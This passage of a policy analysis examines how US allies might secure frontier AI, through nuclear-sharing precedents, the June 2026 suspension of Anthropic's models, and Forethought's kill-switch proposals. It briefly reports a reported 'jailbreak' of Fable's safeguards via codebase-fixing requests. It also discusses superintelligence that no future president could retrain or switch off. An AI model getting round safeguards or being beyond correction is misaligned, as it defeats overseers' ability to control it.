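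The blueprint covers funding, governance and licensing but not military defense. By default, each facility would have the same protection as its host country, so NATO would cover a site in Germany but not one in Ireland or Austria. If India joined, its site would have no American treaty protection either.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that reaching the frontier without Washington's support would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275 billion to $300 billion would go on some 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to house them. Another $80 billion would go on protecting the project from domestic opposition, through measures such as cheaper electricity and payments to communities near the sites. Leicht expects a first, rudimentary model within months of the first clusters opening and possibly a frontier model within about two years of launch.

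Leicht argues that the United States would have strong reasons to break up the coalition and could use trade or security cooperation to do it. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. The core would probably be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Most of these countries also rely on the United States for protection, so the government most likely to pressure the project would also be its main protector.

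Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, its members would withhold the advanced chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. The threat might keep the chips coming, though Leicht calls it a highly risky bet. It would not protect the project from missiles or Chinese hackers.

Belfield doubts that, without American protection, East Asian countries would provide for their own defense or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas. France has since offered to deploy nuclear aircraft to allied countries temporarily, which makes a European umbrella a little more plausible than it was in 2024. The simplest arrangement might be to put the largest training cluster in France. An attack there would hit the territory of a nuclear power with a direct stake in the project, so deterrence would not depend on Washington's willingness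 to fight. But French nuclear weapons would be little use against covert sabotage, and the project's other members would be relying on France instead of the United States.

### Should allies try at all?

Other analysts think allies should not try to build frontier AI. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that every country except the United States and China lacks the money, energy, chips and talent to do so, and that the gap is growing. Leicht recommends that governments sign long-term agreements with several American developers and keep some secure data centers for national security work, with a less advanced model such as Mistral's to fall back on if Washington cuts them off.

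Chatham House similarly argues that the most coherent strategy for many middle powers is to align with the United States or China in exchange for guaranteed access and security. These countries would have no frontier project for a rival to sabotage or a patron to stop. If they chose the United States, their data centers would hold American models, and the United States would have some interest in protecting them.

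*The Moonshot* is partly consistent with this advice. Leicht expects some readers to treat the plan as a blueprint and others as proof that it could never work, and concludes that governments will not spend the $500 billion. Leicht also rejects a cheaper version that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington withholds its best models, such a project will not replace them, and if Washington doesn't, allies can buy them.

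Forethought, a research group, also advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI, because catching up would be very hard. It wants them to use their position in the chip supply chain to secure access to American models. In a later phase they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centers if Washington withdrew that access.

This would turn MAIM into an arrangement between allies, in which they could threaten the patron's data centers. The United States would have to leave its most valuable machines vulnerable to foreign governments, which it would be very unlikely to accept unless it badly needed the allies' chips.

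## What does the 1958 US–UK nuclear agreement show about sharing AI with an ally?

The United States would have the most reason to protect an ally's AI project if the ally shared the results. The closest precedent for such sharing is the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, under which the United States and Britain exchange information about nuclear weapons that American law otherwise keeps secret. Britain got this exception only after it had built its own hydrogen bomb. The precedent fits AI imperfectly because private companies own the best models and thieves could copy them.

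### How Britain lost American secrets and got them back

Britain began work on an atomic bomb early in the Second World War. In August 1943, Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to combine the British and American efforts, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders privately agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war.

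Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement. Few members of Congress knew what he had promised when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, in the summer of 1946. The act prohibited Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain.

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, wanted a bomb "with a bloody Union Jack on top of it", and in January 1947 the government secretly decided to build one alone. By 1949 Britain and the United States were discussing a new partnership. The talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

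Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954, letting officials tell allies about the size and effects of American weapons but not their design. The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on October 4, 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, so American officials had more reason to want capable partners. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan flew to Washington that month, and President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain carried out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test on November 8, after several attempts that fell short.

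In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The responsible committee explained that the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, and that theoretical knowledge or a handful of bombs would not be enough. Only Britain met this standard. Eisenhower signed the change into law on July 2, and the two governments signed their agreement the next day.

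The condition made sense because Britain was already a nuclear power, so American help would not make it one, and British scientists knew enough to give something back. But the condition also rewarded an ally for developing nuclear weapons, which Washington did not want other allies to do. Progress did not guarantee an agreement, either. France tested a bomb in 1960 and never got a similar agreement. The British defense official Joe Pitt-Rashid called the US–UK arrangement "unique in its breadth and depth" in testimony to the House of Lords, recorded in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024).

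### What the agreement allows

*Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, a consolidated text from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, sets out what the two countries may exchange. Each can give the other weapon design information if it decides, after consultation, that the recipient needs it to improve its own weapons. The United States supplies Britain with enriched uranium, other nuclear material and the non-nuclear parts of weapons, and Britain sends the United States nuclear material and equipment. Either country can also sell the other submarine reactors, spare parts and fuel. Neither may transfer a complete nuclear weapon.

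Under the agreement, each country may use what it receives only for defense in their mutual interest, unless they agree otherwise. It needs the other's authorization to pass anything to a third country, and it may not let its protection of classified material fall below the standards in force when the agreement began. Working groups of scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories handle most of the daily exchange, and senior officials supervise them.

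Under the 1958 agreement, each government judges for itself whether sharing would promote its security without unreasonable risk. The two governments have agreed to share only while both countries belong to an "international arrangement" for their mutual defense, which in practice means NATO. The agreement itself contains no promise to defend anyone. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty covers Britain's weapons plants, and the sharing agreement gives Washington another reason to care about them. An AI-sharing agreement on the same pattern would depend on a separate treaty to protect the ally's data centers.

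Most of the agreement never had an end date, but the two governments renewed the article on transfers of material and weapon parts every five or ten years. According to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), the 2014 version provided for uranium transfers "prior to December 31, 2024", and the 2024 version leaves those words out. The change took effect on November 14, 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the amendment also lets Britain supply submarine propulsion technology to the United States and confirms that the two governments will settle disagreements by consultation alone.

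Removing the deadline also ended the British Parliament's regular chance to review the agreement. Pitt-Rashid at first described many of the amendments as housekeeping but dropped the term when members of the committee objected. The committee recommended that the government report to Parliament instead, according to the UK Defence Journal. Twenty-seven members of the House of Commons signed a motion, the UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024), protesting at the loss of regular review.

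Some critics argue that the agreement violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British government replies that the treaty prohibits transferring nuclear weapons, which the agreement does not allow. Critics have a better case under the clause in which the nuclear powers promise to negotiate toward disarmament, because an agreement without an end date suggests that neither country expects to disarm.

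### What Britain gained and what it came to depend on

Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the agreement had certainly saved Britain a lot of money but could not give a figure. Other gains are easier to see. Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, ran on an American reactor, and Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain also received about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a few kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of warheads, in exchange for about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium.

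Pitt-Rashid acknowledged that more goods and materials flow into Britain than out of it. Britain's main contribution is expertise. Few people in the world are qualified to work on nuclear warheads, and a second group of scientists, at Aldermaston in southern England, can check the Americans' reasoning and suggest other solutions. Pitt-Rashid considers this hard to put a price on.

Britain quickly came to depend on American weapons after the 1958 agreement. It dropped one of its own hydrogen bomb designs and built a version of an American warhead instead. In 1960 it canceled its long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt. In 1962 the United States canceled Skybolt because it no longer needed the missile, and Britain had no replacement ready.

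Macmillan met President Kennedy in the Bahamas that December and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963 is separate from the 1958 agreement and covered missiles without warheads. The two governments later extended the 1963 agreement to Trident, the missile that British submarines carry today. Britain builds the submarines and the warheads but draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy in Georgia.

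A British prime minister can order a launch without American consent, so Britain's nuclear force is independent in a crisis. It is much less independent over decades, because Britain does not make the missiles. An ally that gave up its own frontier AI project to rely on an American model would run the risk Britain ran with Skybolt, the missile the United States cancelled, since an American company could retire the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the ally. Britain recovered because the United States had another missile to sell and a president who wanted to keep Macmillan in office.

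### Which parts could carry over to AI?

The legal exception for one ally would be the easiest part of the 1958 arrangement to copy. No law like the McMahon Act covers AI, but the Commerce Department can require licenses for access to models, as it did in June 2026. It could exempt Britain by regulation, as it exempted the Emirati government from chip licenses in July. But a regulation is easy to withdraw. Britain's nuclear exception rests on a law, so no president can end it by reinterpreting an export rule. An AI exception would be about as durable only if Congress wrote it into law.

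The test of competence is harder to apply. No British-owned company has a frontier model, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's best claim to competence is its AI Security Institute. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) suggested that Britain might be ahead of the United States in evaluating AI for the most sensitive security risks. Like Aldermaston, the institute could serve as a second expert team that catches what the first one misses. But Aldermaston's scientists had built hydrogen bombs before the exchange began, whereas the institute studies models that American companies built.

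Requiring a homegrown frontier model would be a bad rule, because it would encourage allies to spend something like Leicht's $500 billion just to show Washington that they could build one. Counting skill in testing, chipmaking or securing networks would avoid this problem and let allies other than Britain qualify. The Netherlands and Japan could trade their chipmaking equipment and materials for access to models, much as Britain traded plutonium for uranium.

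The agreement's secrecy rules could apply to AI almost unchanged. Both governments could vet staff to a common standard, hold models to an agreed level of security and ban transfers to third countries. They would then have to choose how much to share, and could draw on several arrangements from nuclear cooperation. One is AUKUS, the 2021 partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, under which Australia will get submarines with sealed reactors that never need refueling. The United States agreed to share this technology even though Australia has no nuclear weapons, has promised not to enrich uranium and does not meet the "substantial progress" condition for receiving weapon designs.

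| Nuclear arrangement | What the ally gets | Closest AI equivalent | What Washington could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 agreement | Weapon designs, nuclear materials and parts | Training methods and model weights | New information and materials |
| Polaris and Trident sales | Missiles, for which Britain builds warheads | A finished model that the ally adapts and runs itself | Updates and replacements |
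| AUKUS submarines | Sealed reactors that last as long as the submarine | A model locked inside secure hardware on the ally's soil | The next model, and perhaps the keys to this one |
| NATO nuclear sharing | American-held bombs at allied bases | Access to a model on an American company's servers | Everything |

The further down the table an arrangement is, the less an ally can leak and the more easily Washington can cut the ally off. The AUKUS version is a promising compromise for AI. Some current chips can keep a model encrypted except while they are computing with it, so an ally could run the model without being able to copy it. But if the supplier kept the encryption keys, it could switch the model off remotely, which nobody can do to a sealed reactor at sea.

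### Private owners, copies and speed

In 1958 the American government owned its weapon designs and paid for the laboratories that made them, so it could share them without asking anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models, so a treaty requiring Washington to share them would commit it to handing over something it does not own. Zelikow and colleagues argue that the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defense, gives the government enough authority to make AI companies join a defense partnership. They advise against relying on compulsion, partly because the companies' scarce experts come from many countries and need to believe that the work benefits more than one country.

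The 1958 agreement lets either government authorize companies to sell submarine reactors to the other government, and Westinghouse supplied the reactor for the British submarine *Dreadnought* in this way. An AI agreement could similarly authorize OpenAI to install a model on British government computers. But Westinghouse depended heavily on the US Navy's orders, while OpenAI sells mostly to businesses and the public, so Washington would have less influence over whether OpenAI agreed and on what terms.

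Theft would also do more damage with AI. Under the 1958 agreement each country has to keep account of the nuclear material it receives, so missing plutonium should show up in the records, but copying a model's weights would leave nothing missing. Weapon designs are easy to copy too, as Fuchs demonstrated, but the Soviet Union still needed about four years and an enormous industrial effort to turn what he gave it into a bomb. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, and could start within days.

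Warheads can stay in service for decades, so reviewing the 1958 agreement every ten years was frequent enough. AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a treaty limit on the size of shared models or clusters, set in proportion to world capacity in 2024, would be about eleven times too low by 2026. The 1958 agreement partly solves this problem by listing the purposes of the exchange instead of particular designs, and an AI agreement could do the same. But an ally would also need each new model within weeks, because a year-old model may already be too weak to defend a network.

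The clause limiting the recipient to defense uses is the hardest to adapt to AI. Negotiators could separate warheads from power stations, even though both depend on uranium, but the same AI model can write a bank's software and plan an air strike. Restricting Britain to defense uses would deny it most of a shared model's economic value, while allowing any use would mean that American companies were helping to supply their own competitors. The agreement's rules on inventions raise a similar difficulty. A country that makes an invention using the other's information generally has to give up its rights to that invention in the other's territory. A defense ministry can accept that, but a British AI company that improved an American model would lose the rights to its improvements in its largest market.

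### Has anyone proposed it as a model?

No published work appears to propose the 1958 agreement as a model for sharing AI, or to critique that idea in detail. The closest discussion is by Zelikow and colleagues, who compare the choice of AI partners with the arguments over nuclear sharing between 1942 and 1963. They recall that the United States and Britain worked closely at first, then fell out, and eventually repaired the relationship. They propose building on the partnership between the American and British AI institutes and adding other countries on their merits.

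However, they want partners to study what hostile governments could do with advanced AI and prepare defenses, not to jointly own the best commercial models. They also think it "premature and unwise" to rely on atomic comparisons that divide countries into haves and have-nots, mainly because governments have not yet worked out their own relationship with the companies. The "substantial progress" condition divided America's allies in just that way, so this caution applies to it.

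Belfield prefers the F-35 comparison and mentions Polaris and Trident only in passing, as further examples of defense cooperation. CSIS's *The Case for Cooperation* cites the 1946 agreement under which the two countries share intercepted communications. That agreement may be the better comparison in one respect, because intelligence agencies, like users of AI, have to keep exchanging new material and adapting to new technology. It also survived the McMahon Act, which cut off nuclear sharing the same year, so one kind of cooperation can continue while another stops.

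### US–UK cooperation on AI since 2024

In April 2024 the two governments' AI safety institutes signed an agreement to test advanced models together and to share research, model access and staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. By the end of that year they had begun joint tests of unreleased models. Both institutes have since changed their names and shifted their emphasis toward security. In September 2025 the governments signed a broader Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but the US suspended it that December over trade disagreements.

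Britain's access to unreleased models has depended on the companies' goodwill, which proved a weak basis in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

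On October 11, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The McMahon Act kept Britain out of US nuclear cooperation for 12 years. The two cases differ greatly in scale, but Washington changed the terms alone in both, and in 2026 it did not need a law to do so.

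In the week of the White House request, the two defense ministries were expanding their cooperation by setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the partnership will work on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that can operate together at sea and in the air. The announced aims do not give Britain a right to use or test frontier models, so the partnership does not replace the access that the White House had interrupted.

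### AUKUS and the Genesis Mission

Under Pillar II of AUKUS, the three countries develop military technology such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous vehicles. Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* that the partners lack the computing power for this work. Training a model to interpret sonar recordings or control underwater vehicles can take a supercomputer of a kind few countries have, and the US Department of Energy owns several.

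In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to connect its supercomputers and data in a program called the Genesis Mission. The order includes a detailed framework for cooperation with American companies but, by Sofi's account, only one vague sentence about foreign partners. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, all of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

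Allies can build their own machines, as Britain plans to do by 2027, or rent them, as Australia is doing through a secret government cloud that Amazon will run. Sofi considers both routes slow or piecemeal and proposes giving AUKUS members the type of research agreement that Genesis offers American companies. Officials would approve agreed defense projects in advance, review other requests individually and notify Congress of large ones. A model trained on Australian submarine data would stay under Australian control, with technical safeguards to keep the US government from using it alone.

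"Locked out" is a little strong, since the order allows foreign cooperation "to the extent appropriate" and the lack of a procedure does not amount to a ban. Sofi also lists obstacles on the allied side. The United States and Australia do not recognize each other's security clearances, so researchers must be vetted twice, and some Australian companies fear heavy penalties for small breaches of American export rules. Australians also doubt that their data would stay under their control on American machines.

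Britain has an advantage here that Sofi does not discuss. Under the 1958 agreement, its scientists have worked for decades with weapons laboratories that belong to the Department of Energy, which also runs Genesis. The department therefore has long experience of sharing secret work with one foreign government. Britain could not simply use the agreement for general AI research, because it covers nuclear defense, but could cite it as proof that the security problems can be solved.

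### A guarantee of access

British researchers have responded to the June 2026 restrictions with proposals. Robert Trager of Oxford, quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, describes AI as a core national capability and asks whether Britain has reliable access to it. A University of Surrey paper advises Britain not to attempt its own frontier model. It recommends running the best foreign models on machines in Britain, to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and negotiating access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

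Together, these two recommendations come close to an AI version of the 1958 agreement, since they would put the technology on British soil and back it with a treaty. But the treaty would guarantee less than it seems to. In the 1958 agreement, the United States promises to supply nuclear materials only in quantities, at times and on terms "as may be agreed", and Britain has no court to turn to if the Americans stop agreeing. Britain is better protected by what its scientists have learned, which they could use to maintain warheads for years without new American help. An AI model installed in Britain would go out of date much sooner than that knowledge.

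## Could AI weaken the bond between the United States and its allies?

An ally that runs American models under American military protection depends on Washington for both AI and defense. Strategists use the term "decoupling" for the danger that a patron's security might become separate from its allies', so that the patron could stay out of a war if they were attacked. The term is most closely tied to a dispute over Soviet missiles that began in the late 1970s, and AI could revive the danger in several ways.

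### Missiles that could reach Europe but not America

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads. From Soviet territory it could hit any capital in Western Europe but not the continental United States. Meanwhile, American and Soviet negotiators in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were settling on rough equality in the long-range missiles that threatened the two countries' homelands, but they left out the SS-20.

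Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, used a London lecture on October 28, 1977, to urge NATO to restore the "Euro-strategic balance", according to Time's *Meting Moscow’s Threat*. If Soviet SS-20 missiles had destroyed Hamburg, an American president would have had to answer mostly with missiles based outside Europe, and risk a Soviet strike on American cities. De Gaulle had doubted that any president would take that risk, and the SS-20 now let Soviet leaders threaten Europe without threatening the United States.

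Schmidt also disliked having so little say. In early 1978 he privately told American diplomats that SALT might limit cruise missiles while the Soviet Union went on building SS-20s, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. He had hoped to trade the neutron bomb, a planned American weapon, for cuts in SS-20s or Soviet tanks. The US State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom* records that he expected President Carter to drop plans for the weapon and accepted this.

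NATO's ministers responded on December 12, 1979, with the dual-track decision. The United States would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe while the alliance pursued arms control (NATO 1979). Because the new missiles could reach Soviet territory, Soviet leaders could not plan on a nuclear war confined to Western Europe. Critics feared instead that the missiles would let Washington fight such a war without risking American cities.

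The first missiles arrived in late 1983, after huge protests. Schmidt (1984), in *The Future of the Atlantic Alliance*, told an audience in Utah that West Germany already had 5,000 nuclear weapons on its soil. People living near these weapons thought, "very naively, but very correctly", that they were targets for Soviet rockets. Schmidt had opposed the peace movement, but he believed that Germans would not keep accepting a strategy that threatened to destroy their country.

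In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the SS-20s. The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) credits the combination of deployment and negotiation. The treaty ended the dispute by removing the weapon that had caused it, so nobody learned whether the Pershings would have made a president more willing to fight for Hamburg. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that NATO considered a violation.

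### How AI could separate them

Drones could threaten allied data centers much as the Soviet SS-20 missile threatened Western Europe. The SS-20 could hit Europe but not the continental United States, and Iran's drones can cross the Gulf but not the Atlantic. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so Americans could keep training and running models even if an attack destroyed sites in Abu Dhabi. Schmidt feared in 1977 that a president would hold back because fighting was too dangerous, but after a drone attack by a regional enemy, a president would be more likely to hold back because the American loss was small.

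Washington could also keep its best models for itself. Allies would then have to defend their networks with weaker tools than the attackers might have. A rival that found American power grids well protected could attack French or Japanese ones instead, much as it might prefer to attack a weakly protected data center abroad rather than one in Indiana.

A decisive American lead in AI might make allies unnecessary. Today the United States needs allied chipmaking machines, bases and customers. Forethought gives the example of the United States producing 99 percent of the world's output. A country that rich might see little reason to risk a war for Japan.

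But a lead would also make fighting safer. In the earlier account, the United States fights when V + R exceeds F, and better missile defenses and cyber weapons would lower F. The table starts with a war that Washington would stay out of and shows how different leads might change its choice.

| Situation | Ally's worth (V) | Damage from breaking the promise (R) | Losses from fighting (F) | Washington's choice |
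|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive lead | 30 | 20 | 60 | Stay out |
| A lead makes fighting safer | 30 | 20 | 30 | Fight |
| A lead makes fighting safer and the ally less useful | 15 | 20 | 30 | Fight |
| A lead makes fighting safer and the ally nearly useless | 5 | 20 | 30 | Stay out |

R could fall as well, because a country that no longer needs allies has less reason to care whether they trust it. A moderate lead might therefore strengthen American promises, but an overwhelming one might make them meaningless. Nobody has a good way to estimate how large the lead would have to be for the effect to reverse.

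### The cutoff of June 2026

The US government briefly denied allies access to the best American models in June 2026. On June 2, the White House had issued an executive order that gives the federal government a voluntary preview of the most capable new models before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for including a model in the preview is classified. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use in the same class as its more restricted Mythos 5.

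On June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled the models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time.

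The Commerce Department based its order on export controls, which can treat showing technology to a foreigner in California as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of such controls. The order made no exception for allies, so British and Chinese engineers had the same status under it.

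The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. By its account, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and this had exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

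G7 leaders met in France a few days later and discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models to build cyber defenses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the administration would refuse the allies access. RUSI found that the meeting was inconclusive. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

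The department eased the controls in stages. DW reports that a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos 5 first. On June 30, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, and an ally might reasonably wonder what that had involved.

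Selected American government bodies regained access to Mythos 5, as did members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for letting chosen organizations use its strongest cyber models defensively. Anthropic also resumed its plan to add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. On July 1, the European Commission was still negotiating to use Mythos through the program and was relying on an OpenAI cyber model in the meantime.

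NATO leaders met in Ankara a week later. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes allies frustrated by Washington's reversals, though an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

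### What Washington has done since

In July the White House took a larger role, dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Its September request to keep new models from Britain's testers was part of a broader policy, since an official quoted by Stan said American review would come first for "every new frontier model". After the reversal in October, companies may share models with the British institute but are not obliged to, according to The Straits Times.

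The European Union has had less success. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington in June to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that he mainly sought guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models but received no guarantee. The EU did receive informal assurances that members need not copy American export controls on chips. Those assurances had persuaded France to stop blocking the EU's membership.

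Washington may also want to limit how far allies can cooperate without it. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of Pax Silica. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization, but the wording could also cover a joint European and Japanese project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

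### What allies can do

Allies could try to buy access that comes with firmer guarantees. Even before the ban, Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, advised Washington to promote its reliability more than its superiority, and to agree with allies on contingency plans that would keep their services running in a crisis. A contract with an AI company would not be enough, and could not have helped a German customer on June 12, because the order bound Anthropic. Lawfare concludes that contracts and corporate structures can reduce an ally's exposure but can't put an American-owned system beyond the American government's reach. The guarantees would therefore have to come from Washington, which could also break them.

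Forethought suggests that allies give American AI companies more reason to resist a cutoff by using their AI widely, buying large stakes in them, and offering secure data centers in exchange for guaranteed access. A company with many machines and customers abroad would have more to lose from a ban and more influence in a dispute with the White House. Hosting data centers would not protect access by itself, because the June order depended on users' nationality and would also have applied to a model running in Frankfurt.

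Some allies have more direct leverage through the chip supply chain. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, as well as optics, wafers and advanced memory. Brookings argues that they should not use these to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects Washington to react even to a peaceful effort at independence, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip sales or using security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Using security relationships this way would turn a dispute over AI into one about defense.

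The two sides' threats also take effect at different speeds. Anthropic disabled its models on the day the order arrived. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, American companies would keep all the chips they already had, and the shortage would take months to hurt them. An ally that wants to threaten such a cutoff therefore needs another model to rely on in the meantime.

Several governments are paying for such models. Brookings proposes that they share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and testing, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other uses where it matters who controls the system. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would remain subject to American controls. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In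 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to 10 billion euros of public money. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together spend more than $700 billion this year. The allies' projects are so much smaller that they can realistically aim to provide a fallback, but not to match the best American models.

Allies could also turn to Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy running on an ally's own machines. Reiners considers the models comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer them "at least on the margin" after the Anthropic ban. RUSI reports that Singapore's national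 AI program already builds on Qwen.

A downloaded Chinese model goes out of date, and China decides whether to publish the next one. If Japan used Chinese models for sensitive work, it would also be relying on the country that its alliance with the United States is largely meant to deter. Using a Chinese model for translation or customer service is much easier to reconcile with an American alliance than using one to defend a military network. Europe is moving away from China in trade, with France and Germany pressing for new powers to close whole markets to Chinese goods.

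### Forethought's plan

Forethought wants middle powers to bargain while the United States still needs them to compete with China. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that other countries will otherwise fall far behind. In the first stage of its plan, allies would keep as much economic and military power as they could, mainly by getting access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies.

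By Forethought's reasoning, access to American models might be enough for allies, because AI creates value in combination with factories, workers, brands and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies competed for customers, prices would fall and much of the gain would go to the countries using the models. This depends on competition lasting and on Washington allowing sales, which it stopped for 18 days in June.

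To bargain for access, allies could threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refused and Beijing offered it. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would currently consider.

The most drastic proposal, which comes later in this stage, is for allies to demand "kill switches", a means of destroying American data centers if Washington cut off their AI access. Without them, allies that had agreed to supply chips in exchange for that access might find that a United States with superintelligence no longer needed the chips and could drop its side of the deal. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

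In the second stage, allies would press for superintelligence built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought argues that the United States would give up little, since it could still grow rich. But the restraint would hold only if no future president could retrain, replace or switch off the system. Forethought says this could require an "insane degree" of irreversible handover to AI, and that other countries would struggle to verify it.

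Forethought also considers whether stronger middle powers would be good for the world. They would prevent a failure of American politics from becoming a global one, but more independent powers could also lead to more wars and faster races to build dangerous technology.

### Would kill switches steady an alliance or break it?

The case for giving allies kill switches for American data centers resembles the case for mutual vulnerability between nuclear rivals. Suppose Washington would gain 40 by dropping its deal with allies but lose 200 if they responded by destroying its data centers. It would keep the deal if it thought the chance of that response was above 20 percent. Allies could then send their chips with more confidence, because they would keep their leverage even after the United States stopped depending on them.

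Washington seems to have little reason to believe the chance was that high. The allies would be attacking a nuclear power that, by assumption, had just become far stronger. If Japan attacked, it would also lose its protector and face China alone. In his list of strategic principles, Schmidt warned that the worst thing a state can do is make a threat it is not prepared to carry out. Washington would have strong reason to hide its data centers or disable the switches before it withdrew access.

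Kill switches would also be dangerous even if everyone kept the deal. If ten allies each held one, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of losing control of it to hackers or a rogue official, the chance of at least one loss would be nearly 10 percent a year. Requiring several governments to act together would make such accidents rarer, but it would make the threat to use the switches less believable.

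Forethought also recommends that middle powers keep nuclear forces able to survive a first strike, which would give them more leverage in the second stage. Britain would be in an odd position because its warheads are carried by American missiles.

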